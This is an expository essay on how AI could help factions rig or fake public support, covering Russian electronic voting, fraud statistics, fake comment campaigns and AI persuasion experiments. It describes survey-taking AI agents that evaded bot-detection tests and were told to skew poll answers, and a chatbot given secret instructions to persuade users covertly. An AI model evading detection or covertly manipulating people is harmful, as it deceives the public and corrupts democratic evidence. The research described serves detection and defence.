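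By the autumn of 2024, more than 95 percent of Muscovites who voted did so electronically. Riddle's *Why Russia’s electronic voting system threatens electoral integrity worldwide* attributes this to the system's default setting. Before that election, Pertsev (2024) predicted that nearly abandoning paper ballots would make it easy to guarantee victory for even dull candidates.

The rest of Russia has been slower to adopt electronic voting. EPDE's *Russian authorities shelve plans for mass rollout of electronic voting* summarizes reporting by Verstka that the Kremlin feared cyberattacks and that voters had shown little interest. Regional governments weren't keen either, because only officials in Moscow could adjust the online results. A governor who delivers votes has bargaining power, which he would lose if Moscow could produce them directly. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) adds that wartime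 internet blackouts led the election commission to stop expanding the system. The system had looked convenient for the authorities partly because it let them check who had voted and probably how.

A small staff that controls a central database can change an election result with ordinary software, without AI. AI could reduce that staff further by doing the programming, data entry and checking that now take skilled people.

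### The operators who walked out

The 1986 presidential election in the Philippines shows how much trouble such people can cause. Ferdinand Marcos, who had ruled since 1965, called a snap election for 7 February and ran against Corazon Aquino, the widow of a murdered opposition leader. The official election commission ran a computerized count in Manila, while a citizens' group called NAMFREL had volunteers across the country collect precinct results and add them up separately. NAMFREL's running total had Aquino ahead, while the commission's had Marcos ahead.

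On the night of 9 February, about thirty of the commission's computer operators walked out of the counting center. They said the totals on the public tally board didn't match the figures on their computers. Journalists and foreign observers were in Manila for the election, so the accusation spread quickly. The operators' leader, Linda Kapunan, was married to one of the officers plotting against Marcos, so politics may have played some part in the protest. But she and her colleagues had seen both sets of numbers, which few people outside the commission had.

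The count continued despite the operators' walkout, and on 15 February the National Assembly, which Marcos's party controlled, declared him the winner by about 1.5 million votes. He fled the country ten days later, after part of the army rebelled and huge crowds came out to protect the rebels. The walkout was only one of the causes of his fall, but it helped turn a widespread suspicion of fraud into common knowledge.

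A modern Marcos could have software do the operators' work, leaving nobody to walk out. In 1986, that would have removed one of the two ways the fraud was exposed, but NAMFREL would still have had its own count.

### Checking the count from outside

A parallel count works because every polling station produces its own record before anyone adds up a national total. If observers keep copies of those records, they can compare them with each station's published result and recalculate the total. Venezuela's opposition collected tally sheets this way in 2024. A mismatch at one station could be a clerical error, but hundreds of mismatches favoring one candidate are hard to explain as honest mistakes.

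Observers can check a national result using records from a sample of polling stations. Suppose a candidate's share varies between stations of similar size with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. A random sample of 1,000 stations will estimate his national share to within about one point, 95 times out of 100. If the official result is eight points higher than the sample, chance is an implausible explanation. The sample does have to be random, and observers have to get into the stations. *About 60% of Paper Votes for United Russia Might be Fabricated* (Khairutdinov, 2026) cites reports that in Russia in 2026, officials denied observers access and some observers were beaten or detained.

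AI could produce convincing false records and might help a government dismiss real videos of fraud as fakes. Records that several rival parties have signed and kept are harder to discredit, because a forger would have to explain why his opponents' copies all match one another.

Where observers can't gather enough records, analysts look for traces of fraud in the official figures. The best-known test in Russia comes from the physicist Sergey Shpilkin, who began studying the country's election statistics in 2007. It relies on the fact that stuffing ballot boxes for one party raises both turnout and that party's share of the vote.

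Suppose a polling station has 1,000 registered voters, and 300 vote honestly, 105 for the ruling party and 195 for others. The ruling party has 35 percent of the vote on a turnout of 30 percent. If officials add 300 false ballots for the ruling party, turnout rises to 60 percent and the party's share to 67.5 percent, but the other parties still have 195 votes. An analyst who knows from honest stations that the ruling party normally gets 105 votes for every 195 cast for others can work out that about 300 of its 405 votes are surplus. On a chart of turnout and ruling-party support at many stations, the honest stations cluster together and the stuffed ones trail away toward high turnout and high support.

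United Russia officially won 58 percent of the party-list vote in 2026. Khairutdinov reports a calculation, based on Shpilkin's method, that its real share was at most 35 percent and that about 18.4 million of its 30 million paper votes may have been false. The newspaper Novaya Gazeta Europe estimated a similar share. Shukshin notes that estimates of the false votes range from 9 to 18 million because the data were incomplete and analysts used different methods.

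Meduza's *Proof that Russia’s 2026 State Duma elections were the dirtiest parliamentary elections* (2026) plotted preliminary results from 82,124 precincts, about 85 percent of the total. In 2021 most precincts clustered around a turnout of 35 to 40 percent, with about 30 percent for United Russia. In 2026 that cluster was much smaller and the tail much denser. The party's share in the cluster rose to about 35 percent, so its real support may have grown slightly since 2021, even though the election was dirtier.

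These tests alone can't prove that anyone cheated. Meduza distinguishes an anomaly, a departure from expected voting patterns, from a falsification, a crime that would have to be proved in court. If an employer sends his whole workforce to vote for the ruling party, turnout and the party's share will both rise without any false ballots. Some of the 18.4 million surplus votes may therefore have come from real people under pressure. That would still be manipulation, but it would need the cooperation of thousands of employers.

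Shpilkin's method also needs enough honest polling stations for comparison. Leonid Volkov of the Anti-Corruption Foundation, a Russian opposition group, was among those who criticized its use in 2026 for this reason. The method also can't properly measure fraud in which officials move votes from one party to another, because that doesn't change turnout. Shukshin identified 73 changes to Moscow's published figures, all of which moved votes between parties and none of which involved ballot stuffing. Here too, anyone who had saved the earlier figures could see the changes.

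These tests can't be applied to most of Moscow's 2026 vote. About 80 percent of the city's votes were electronic, and officials published them without a breakdown by polling station, so Khairutdinov and his colleagues had to leave Moscow out of their estimate. The election was also the first federal one to use GAS Vybory 2.0, a new national tabulation system. After hackers broke into the developer's files, *Russia’s Digital Elections System Creation and Vulnerabilities Disclosed* (Feoktistov, 2026) reported weaknesses that would allow someone to tamper with results and voter rolls, though this doesn't prove that anyone used them.

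Statistical tests for election fraud often detect human habits, such as the preference for round numbers that appeared clearly in the Russian results. These tests will probably become less reliable as people who forge results get better tools. Independent copies of polling-station records should stay useful longer, because making the official figures look more realistic doesn't change a copy that someone else holds. A faction can prevent such copies by excluding observers or abolishing paper records, but its rivals can then see that it has refused to let anyone check.

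### What discovery costs

A faction can lose its own supporters when its cheating is exposed, as Reuter and Szakonyi found in a survey of 2,010 Russians in November and December 2016, shortly after a Duma election. Each respondent read about a fictional 50-year-old United Russia candidate who had adopted two disabled children and wanted to support local schools and build roads. About a quarter read nothing about cheating. The rest read that he was known to have given voters presents, threatened colleagues to make them vote, or organized buses to take people to vote at several polling stations.

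News of cheating reduced the share of respondents who said they would probably or definitely vote for him:

| Respondents | No cheating mentioned | Cheating mentioned | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong United Russia supporters | 62.8% | 29.5% | 33.3 |
| Weak supporters | 46.9% | 26.5% | 20.4 |
| Opposition supporters | 29.2% | 15.7% | 13.5 |

Strong supporters were more likely to back the candidate to begin with, so their support could fall further. Relative to where each group started, the losses were much closer, at 53, 43 and 46 percent. But the share of strong supporters who said they would not vote for the candidate, rather than that they were unsure, rose from 10.5 to 43.2 percent. Reuter and Szakonyi attribute this to strong supporters' greater faith in Russian elections. Consistent with that explanation, the effect was larger among respondents who thought the elections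 were honest, and smaller among those who read political news online, where they might already have heard about fraud.

A second survey, of 1,600 Russians in May 2018, again found that news of multiple voting reduced support for the candidate most among people who backed the regime. It also asked some respondents whether they would vote. The news lowered their average answer on a five-point scale from 3.44 to 2.89, with no significant difference between supporters and opponents of Vladimir Putin. So the regime could not count on the news keeping its opponents at home while its own voters turned out.

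Both experiments presented the cheating to participants as an accepted fact. A real government would deny it, and many of its supporters would believe the denial, so Reuter and Szakonyi caution that the true effect could be smaller. It could also be larger, since a real candidate's fraud might disappoint people more than an imaginary candidate's. The experiments don't show that fraud loses more votes than it adds, but they do suggest that a faction with real supporters has more to lose from being caught than a faction without any.

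## Can AI fake grassroots support?

A faction that can't win an honest vote and doesn't control the people who count votes can try to invent supporters instead. Fake grassroots support can include petitions, crowd images, messages and poll answers. Creating it doesn't require control of the state, so factions still trying to take power can use it too. AI can already produce most of it cheaply. There is much less evidence that it has changed what powerful people do, and it seems to have worked best when it reached them through channels they already paid attention to, such as a public consultation or a news outlet.

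### From bots to swarms

Before generative AI, faking a crowd online took either crude software or a large staff. Simple bots posted near-identical messages on a fixed schedule, which made them fairly easy to spot. Russia's Internet Research Agency employed people to pose as Americans on Twitter in 2016, which was more convincing but slow. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1 percent of users saw 70 percent of the agency's content, and that researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. The agency may still have partly succeeded, because it also wanted to spread distrust.

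Schroeder and colleagues expect "malicious AI swarms" to remove the limits on such campaigns. They define a swarm as AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal in different voices, adjust to reactions in real time, need little human supervision and can work on several platforms. Older bots could post a slogan repeatedly but couldn't answer personal questions from someone who suspected they were fake.

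Suppose a faction wants people to think that the country is demanding a state of emergency. One persona, after six months of complaining about prices and talking about football in a shopkeepers' group, mentions a burglary. In a students' group on another platform, a persona that has always criticized the government reluctantly concedes that something has to be done. Other personas like both posts and argue over the details. A real shopkeeper who reads both groups will think that even people who usually disagree now agree on the need for action.

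Schroeder and colleagues call the result synthetic consensus, an illusion of majority agreement that seems to cross political divides. It works because people often adjust their opinions to match what they think their peers believe, and the swarm's voices look independent. Real people may then repeat the message, at which point some of the support is genuine.

Some elements of AI-faked grassroots support have already appeared. Schroeder and colleagues cite experiments in which people rated AI-written falsehoods as more human-like than human-written ones, and others in which conversations with a language model shifted deep-seated beliefs. Deepfakes appeared in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. A pro-Kremlin network called Pravda has copied articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, apparently so that AI companies will collect them as training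 data.

Schroeder and colleagues predict this kind of swarm but cite no operation that had all five traits. They say the harms depend on how platforms and governments respond, and they don't show that a synthetic consensus has ever influenced a government.

The operations that OpenAI has exposed are less advanced. Connecticut Public (2025) describes a Chinese operation that used ChatGPT to write both posts and replies to them, to make it look like a conversation was under way. The operators both praised and criticized the closure of the American aid agency USAID. OpenAI (2025) also reported a comment-spamming campaign, apparently run from the Philippines, that supported President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. and mocked his vice president and former ally, Sara Duterte. Although this was a contest between two factions of one elite, the campaign used AI only to supply short comments. A year later, according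 to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), operators posing as Chinese immigrants in the United States asked ChatGPT for code to automate their logins and manage accounts on several platforms. People still ran the operation but were automating more of the routine work.

OpenAI can only catch people who use its own products. A careful operator would run an open-weight model on private computers, where no AI company could watch, so the known cases probably overrepresent careless operators.

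### Letters to legislators

Politicians learn what the public wants partly from their mail. In 2020, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether AI could pass for a constituent. As they explain for Brookings, they had undergraduates write left-wing and right-wing letters about gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. They then trained GPT-3, OpenAI's best language model at the time, on those letters and had it write new ones. The New Republic's *Here's What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians* reports that they sent 32,000 emails to more than 7,000 American state legislators, half written by students and half by GPT-3.

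Kreps and Kriner measured how often the legislators replied, assuming that an office wouldn't answer a letter it recognized as machine-written. Offices answered roughly one letter in six, and GPT-3's letters got replies about two percentage points less often than the students'. Gothamist's *Politicians can’t tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents* reports similar reply rates on guns and health, more replies to GPT-3 on education, and more replies to the students on policing, reproductive rights and taxes.

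The students weren't real constituents either, so the experiment shows that GPT-3 could fake a constituent's letter nearly as well as a student could. But a model can write 10,000 different letters in an afternoon, which would take a person about 1,700 hours at ten minutes each. Today's models would also make fewer mistakes than GPT-3, which wrote a letter in which "Rebecca" described herself as a single father. The office that received the letter asked whether it had her name right, but it also asked to meet her.

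A legislator who replies politely to a letter won't necessarily change their vote. Letters would help a faction mainly when it needed votes in parliament, for example to impeach a rival, and then only with legislators who were undecided and worried about their seats. They would be less useful in a coup, because military officers don't get mail from constituents.

### Polls

AI may be able to fake poll responses as well as letters, even though pollsters choose whom to ask, because many pollsters now recruit people online and pay them a small sum for each survey. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent to take such surveys. He gave it an age, income, education and home state, and it used its earlier answers to stay consistent. It also imitated human mouse movements and typed with plausible mistakes. It passed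 99.8 percent of 6,000 trials of questions designed to catch bots and inattentive people.

Westwood then told the agents to favor the Republicans, and the Republican share in a question about the 2028 presidential election rose from 38.3 percent to 97.3 percent. When he told them to favor the Democrats instead, it was 1 percent. The agents still accurately reported the party affiliations they had been assigned, so weighting the sample by party would not have removed the bias.

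He also examined seven leading national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign, which averaged 1,599 respondents. He calculated that 10 to 52 false answers would have put the other candidate ahead, and 55 to 97 would have made that lead larger than the margin of error.

The numbers are so small because the race was so close. If a poll has n real respondents and a share s of them supports a faction, with everyone else against it, the faction needs n × (1 − 2s) false answers to draw level. For a poll of 1,600 people, that gives:

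| Real support | False answers needed for a tie | Their share of the final sample |
|---|---|---|
| 49% | 32 | 2% |
| 45% | 160 | 9% |
| 40% | 320 | 17% |
| 30% | 640 | 29% |
| 20% | 960 | 38% |

False answers to a poll can turn a narrow deficit into a narrow lead, but a faction with 20 percent support would have to supply more than a third of the sample to show a majority. It would then have to do the same to every other pollster whose results could contradict the first poll. An attacker also has to open accounts with a survey company and be selected for the right poll. Polls that recruit by random telephone numbers or postal addresses are probably immune, as Westwood acknowledges.

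Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood's paper and two later ones overstate their case and conflate separate risks. The journal that had published Westwood rejected the critics' reply. One of the critics works for the survey platform Prolific and another used to advise it, so their argument should be read with some caution. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* covers a study, also partly by Prolific employees, that found little sign of chatbots in survey data so far.

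In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) give the best estimate of how many online survey respondents are already AI agents. They first gave a survey with 12 detection tests to 211 people in person to learn how often real people failed. They kept the five tests that worked best. One measured typing rhythm, another set tasks that are easy for AI but hard for people, and two hid instructions in transparent text that only software would read. Of the people tested in person, 2.4 percent failed at least one of the five. On seven online platforms, the figure ranged from 6 percent on Prolific to 41 percent on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Some of those failures came from people who looked up or pasted in their answers, so the share of AI agents may be lower.

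Independent experts who hadn't seen the tests built six agents to beat them, and the tests caught all six. One expert with full knowledge of the tests built an agent that they never caught. That agent took 22.5 minutes to finish a survey that took people about 8, and it cost $6.23 to run for each survey, which paid $1. Zhang and colleagues conclude that nobody could make money with it. But a faction trying to fake public support doesn't need to make money from the surveys, and at that price even the 960 false answers in the last row of the table would cost about $6,000. Secrecy about the tests is therefore a better defense against political fraud than the expense of passing them.

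### Public consultations

Some governments invite anyone to comment on a proposed rule. These consultations are easier to flood than polls because participants select themselves.

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic equally. The New York attorney general's office concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by the broadband industry was responsible for about 8.5 million of the fake comments, which supported repeal and mostly used the names of real people who hadn't agreed to it. A 19-year-old student used invented names to submit 7.7 million comments opposing repeal, and neither the student nor the campaign needed anything like today's AI.

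The fake comments probably didn't decide the outcome. The commission's Republican majority had proposed the repeal and voted for it, 3 to 2. But the fake comments made it harder to see what real people had written. Ryan Singel, a researcher at Stanford, identified about 800,000 uniquely worded comments and found that 99.7 percent of them opposed repeal. With millions of forgeries on both sides, the commission could easily dismiss the comments altogether.

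A more recent campaign may have affected a regulator's decision. In June 2025 the air quality agency for the Los Angeles area voted on rules to shift sales of home heaters from gas to electricity. According to Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, the agency received more than 20,000 comments against the rules, when most items attract fewer than ten. The board rejected the rules by 7 votes to 5, and people inside the agency thought the comments had almost certainly influenced the vote. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had organized the campaign through CiviClick, which advertises itself as an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform".

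Staff grew suspicious of the emails, one of which thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that the agency itself had written. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that the staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders and got five replies. Two people confirmed that they had written the emails, and three knew nothing about them.

Three out of five is such a small sample that it is consistent with anything from about 15 to 95 percent of the comments being fake. People whose names had been misused may also have been more likely to answer, or less likely if they took the inquiry for spam. CiviClick's chief executive said the company had contacted more than half a million people in the region, and he denied using AI to write the messages in this campaign. Planning Magazine notes that the regulator never concluded that AI had written them.

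The board had other reasons to vote no. Klink pointed out that almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge any ban or penalty in court. Klink credited the emails with "turning the tide", but he did so in a sponsored article about the success of his own campaign.

In North Carolina, two county commissioners received emails supporting a gas pipeline, apparently from constituents and again sent through CiviClick. When the commissioners replied, the constituents said they had sent no such emails. Checking 20,000 emails this way would be impractical.

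### The fans of Ibrahim Traoré

Captain Ibrahim Traoré took power in Burkina Faso in a coup in September 2022. A few months later, videos circulated in which AI avatars posing as American supporters of African unity urged people to back his government. Someone made them with Synthesia, a commercial tool meant for uses like corporate training, and the company banned the user.

Many more followed in 2025. AI versions of R. Kelly, Beyoncé and other singers performed songs praising Traoré, and other videos credited him with speeches he never gave and housing estates that didn't exist. One of the R. Kelly songs reportedly got more than two million views on YouTube. Political sympathizers in Burkina Faso and abroad spread the videos, but some of their makers seem to have wanted advertising revenue. Traoré's defiance of France has made him popular with young people in much of Africa, so videos praising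 him attract viewers.

These videos are very weak evidence of how much support Traoré has at home. People can watch a video without endorsing him, and one person can account for many views. Many of the songs are in English, but Burkina Faso conducts official business in French, and most people there speak Mooré, Dioula or another local language. Only a minority of the population uses the internet. A creator paid by the view would also make the same video even if no one in Burkina Faso liked him, as long as enough people in Nigeria or Ghana did.

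He does have real supporters. Thousands rallied in the capital, Ouagadougou, in April 2025, after the government said it had foiled a coup. But his government has also abducted journalists and sent critics to fight at the front, so praise from people inside the country is hard to interpret too. No election has tested his support. In 2024 the military government extended its rule by five years, and in January 2026 it dissolved all political parties. Traoré was still in power then, having survived several alleged plots, but nobody has established how much his fame online helped him and how much he relied on the soldiers and security services he commanded.

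### Invented journalists

Invented people can reach a larger audience if a real publication prints what they write. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (8 October 2026) describes an Iranian campaign built on this idea. The operators made up seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and write pitches to editors. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of the articles between July 2025 and October 2026. One outlet had almost 2 million followers on Facebook.

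The same operators generated batches of social media comments, which got few likes, views or replies. OpenAI compared the campaigns in its report and found that planting stories in established outlets seemed to reach more people than running fake accounts. But the outlets varied in how much checking they did. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the Middle East Monitor published at least 21 articles by four of the fake authors, and that one fake author posted on Daily Kos in a community section that anyone can join and that staff don't review in advance.

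A Russian campaign in the same report did get a politician to respond. Its operators claimed to have impersonated a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place. After a Polish news site picked up the story, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning people who professed support for Bandera from entering the country. The operators had used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors. They had also set up a fake research center in Latin America and staffed it with real people who apparently didn't know whom they worked for.

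NPR adds that the operators took credit for events they hadn't caused. A faction that hires such people may therefore overestimate its own popularity. If its leaders believe their contractors have persuaded half the country, they may start a confrontation they can't win.

The Iranian journalists lent a few opinions some credibility, but seven authors are too few to suggest a mass movement. To do that, the operators would have needed the outlets to report on supporters who didn't exist, and a reporter who looked for them would have found nobody.

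### Proving that supporters are people

Platforms used to catch fake accounts by looking for ones that behaved too much alike. Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to keep scanning for suspicious coordination and to let outsiders audit the results. They expect operators of fake accounts to respond by training AI swarms to behave like real movements. Fake coordination is also hard to identify because members of real movements share slogans and all post at once when something happens.

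Even an accurate detector can flag many real supporters as fake. Suppose a million accounts support a faction, 1 percent of them are fake, and a detector catches 90 percent of the fakes. Suppose it also wrongly flags 2.4 percent of real people, the error rate that Zhang and colleagues found for their survey tests. It would flag 9,000 fake accounts and 23,760 real ones, so nearly three-quarters of the flagged accounts would belong to real supporters. If 10 percent of the accounts were fake, that share would drop to 19 percent. In either case, a rival could quote the total number of flagged accounts and call the movement a fraud.

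A platform can ask participants for proof of personhood instead of trying to detect machines. This is a credential showing that each participant is a real person and, ideally, hasn't already taken part under another name. It might come from a government identity document or, as with the company World, an iris scan. Cryptography can let people use the credential without revealing who they are. Neither Egypt's 2013 Tamarod petition nor the 2025 online poll in which young Nepalis chose a candidate for interim prime minister could show publicly that each participant was a separate citizen. A petition using such credentials could show this if they also recorded citizenship.

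Schroeder and colleagues support stronger proof of identity but don't think it would solve the problem. Millions of people online have no identity documents, biometric scans threaten privacy, and criminals can hijack verified accounts. Dissidents may be afraid to register. People can also sell or lend their credentials, although a faction would at least have to pay for each one it bought, and any seller could reveal the scheme.

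In a contest between factions, the biggest weakness is probably that whoever issues the credentials could abuse that power. A government that controls the identity register could create citizens who don't exist, or cancel the credentials of people who support its rivals. Many names on its opponents' petition would then appear unverified, while every name on its own would pass the check. Rivals would have reason to trust the system only if they could inspect it or if someone independent ran it.

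### Real supporters dismissed as fake

As fakes improve, real evidence also becomes easier to deny. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this the liar's dividend. A ruler facing a genuine protest movement could claim that bots wrote its messages and that videos of its crowds were AI-generated. Schroeder and colleagues warn that false accusations of being a bot could discredit real users, and that some manipulators may even welcome exposure because it spreads doubt about everyone else.

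Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested the liar's dividend in survey experiments with more than 15,000 Americans, published in 2024. Participants learned of a politician's scandal, and some then read a statement in which he called the story misinformation. The denial raised support for him when participants had read about the scandal, but generally not when they had seen it on video. The experiments ran between 2020 and 2022, before realistic AI video was common, so denials may work better against video now. The scandals also involved embarrassing remarks, so the findings may not apply to doubts about the size of a movement.

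Donald Trump made this kind of claim about a crowd in August 2024. Kamala Harris, his opponent in the presidential election, had spoken to thousands of people at an airport near Detroit. Trump wrote that nobody had been there and that her campaign had used AI to create the crowd. Some of his supporters repeated the claim, but reporters had attended the rally, and many people in the crowd had filmed it. A movement whose members had only posted online would have had no such witnesses.

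## Can personalized persuasion create real support?

Real citizens can vote and join demonstrations, so a faction would gain more by persuading them than by inventing fake ones. Experiments leave little doubt that a conversation with AI can change people's political opinions and even get them to sign petitions. There is much less reason to think that a faction could reach enough people, and keep them persuaded long enough, to make an unpopular cause popular.

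### Conversation and personalization

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested how well 19 AI models could change people's minds on 707 political issues. Nearly 77,000 British adults took part between December 2024 and May 2025. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model for about nine minutes, and rated the statement again. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

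Some participants only read a 200-word argument by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. It moved them by 6.1 points, as Hackenburg and colleagues report, and a conversation with the same model moved people by 2.9 points more. A plain message therefore achieved about two-thirds of what a conversation did. Other changes added less than conversation:

| Change | Added persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Holding a conversation instead of sending a message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
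| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Drafting at least 12 replies and sending the one that a second model rates most persuasive (open models) | 2.3 |
| Training the model with ten times as much computing power | 1.6 |
| Personalizing the argument | 0.4 |

To personalize the argument, the researchers gave the models each participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it. In some versions they also used details such as age, gender and party. No version increased persuasion by more than one point. The researchers estimated that an AI combining the most effective settings could move people by about 16 points, or 26 if they initially disagreed with its position.

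In a smaller experiment, personalization seemed to matter more. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate either a human or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had personal details about its opponent, the odds that the opponent would end up agreeing more were 81 percent higher than in debates between humans. Without those details, GPT-4 had no statistically significant advantage over human debaters. But the 81 percent estimate is uncertain, with a range of 26 to 161 percent, so we can't tell precisely how much the details contributed. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that messages adapted to the reader were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Interactive messages had no clear advantage either, which conflicts with the much larger British study.

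Personal data may matter so little because a model can respond to the objections someone raises in conversation without being given their age or voting history. If so, a faction wouldn't need a file on every citizen, but it would need citizens to be willing to talk to the model.

AI has also overtaken expert persuaders. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win a £1,000 prize. They moved people by 8.3 points, and AI moved people 4.6 points more. Coaching the debaters with the same AI narrowed the gap only slightly. The gap closed when the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a human. Without those limits, the AI produced nearly 300 words almost at once, while the debaters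 took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply. A faction that once needed thousands of skilled canvassers could now use software, at least for written conversations.

### Votes and signatures

Moving an opinion a few points along a scale may not change anyone's vote. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, therefore asked participants whom they would vote for if the election were that day. More than 2,300 Americans talked to a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential race. Later experiments included about 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles before their countries' 2025 elections.

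Americans who talked to the pro-Harris model were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose Harris than those who talked to the pro-Trump model, who were 2.2 points more likely to choose Trump. In Canada and Poland, the differences ranged from about 6 to 10 points. These figures compare models that argued for opposite sides, so they overstate how many votes a single conversation changed. Answers from before and after the conversation differed by about 1 to 2 points in the United States and 5 to 7 in Canada. These shifts occurred even though participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

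The American conversations also made the favored candidate's existing supporters about two points more likely to say they would vote. The Canadian conversations had no significant overall effect on turnout. All these results are based on stated intentions, and the researchers didn't check who actually voted.

More than half of the effect wears off within about a month. In the British study, between 36 and 42 percent of the change remained after a month. Lin and colleagues estimated that slightly more than a third of the change in Americans' candidate preference lasted over a month. They got this figure by checking whether the people who had moved most during the conversation still held their new views. When they compared the two groups at the follow-up, the remaining difference in candidate preference was too small to distinguish from zero. Harris's advantage in vote choice was still about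 3 points, but Trump's had disappeared. This decay matters less to a faction that wants votes next Sunday than to one that plans to cite the result a year later, when many of the voters may have changed their minds again.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured behavior directly in two experiments with nearly 15,000 British adults. AI tried to get participants to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and child poverty. To sign, they had to open a separate website and enter their name and email address. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with conversations on a neutral topic.

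Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the effect on opinions had almost no correlation (0.05) with the effect on signatures. Arguments full of facts were the most effective at changing opinions but the least effective at getting signatures. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. So AI may be better at getting a faction's sympathizers to act than at winning over its opponents. If so, a popular faction would gain more from AI persuasion, because it has more sympathizers.

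A petition gathered this way would be signed by real people, unlike the forged comments sent to American regulators. But signing takes a minute and carries little risk in Britain. None of these experiments tested whether AI could persuade someone to join an illegal strike or stand in front of soldiers, and an ethics board probably wouldn't allow such a test.

### Reaching people outside a survey

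Participants in these experiments were paid to talk about politics. A faction would need another way to get citizens' attention, and controlling a popular chatbot seems an obvious one. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this by building their own chatbot. They recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began.

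For the next eight weeks, one group used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against their views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The instructions told it to mention the subject only when it fit naturally into the conversation. The other participants used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had one openly persuasive conversation on the same subject.

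The secret campaign moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. Velez and colleagues also treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote in a hypothetical referendum. The open conversation changed the result by 21 percentage points, while the secret campaign changed it by 1 point, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

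Part of the explanation is that the subject rarely came up. Participants had to hold at least ten conversations a week, and the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the site halfway through, yet 40 percent of the group never saw the payment mentioned. But the estimated effect on people who received at least one of the secret arguments was not much larger, still only 0.068 standard deviations. A passing remark in a conversation about household bills is probably less persuasive than a long argument.

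The secret campaign also made participants slightly more likely to think the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it or recommend it to a friend. Velez and colleagues note that a company could raise politics more often or argue harder, but that users and outside auditors would then notice the campaign more easily. They also cite Anthropic's figures on Americans' use of its chatbot Claude. In the last week of September 2026, shortly before the midterm elections, only about one conversation in 200 concerned elections or voting.

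A rough calculation shows why attention matters so much. The change in a faction's national support is approximately

share of voters who have the conversation × effect of the conversation × share of the effect that lasts

Suppose a faction has 40 percent support, and a conversation with its AI makes each voter 10 points more likely to back it. If 5 percent of voters have the conversation, national support rises by half a point, and a month later less than 0.2 points of that gain remains. If every voter has the conversation, support reaches 50 percent that day and falls back to about 43 percent within a month. Either result could decide a close election. A faction that started with 20 percent would still be far from a majority, even if it reached every voter. The calculation assumes that the faction's rivals do nothing, although they could use the same software.

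A faction in power might avoid some of these limits by blocking its rivals' models and making the conversations compulsory in schools and workplaces. It would then have everyone's attention, but it might win no more approval than China's political education seems to have won among the students Huang surveyed.

Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter suggests that the number of people who see a message is a poor measure of its influence. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, linked a survey of about 1,500 Americans to the posts that could have appeared in their Twitter feeds. In the last month of the campaign, respondents could have seen an average of about 4 posts a day from the Russian accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from American politicians. Strong Republicans saw far more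 of the Russian posts than others, so much of the material reached people who were already likely to vote for Trump. The researchers compared answers from before and near the end of the campaign and found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarization or voting.

That study covers one platform and can't rule out effects too small for its sample to detect. It also concerns short posts, mostly without back-and-forth with readers. AI personas that hold long conversations could be more persuasive, but they would have to compete for attention with the same newspapers and politicians.

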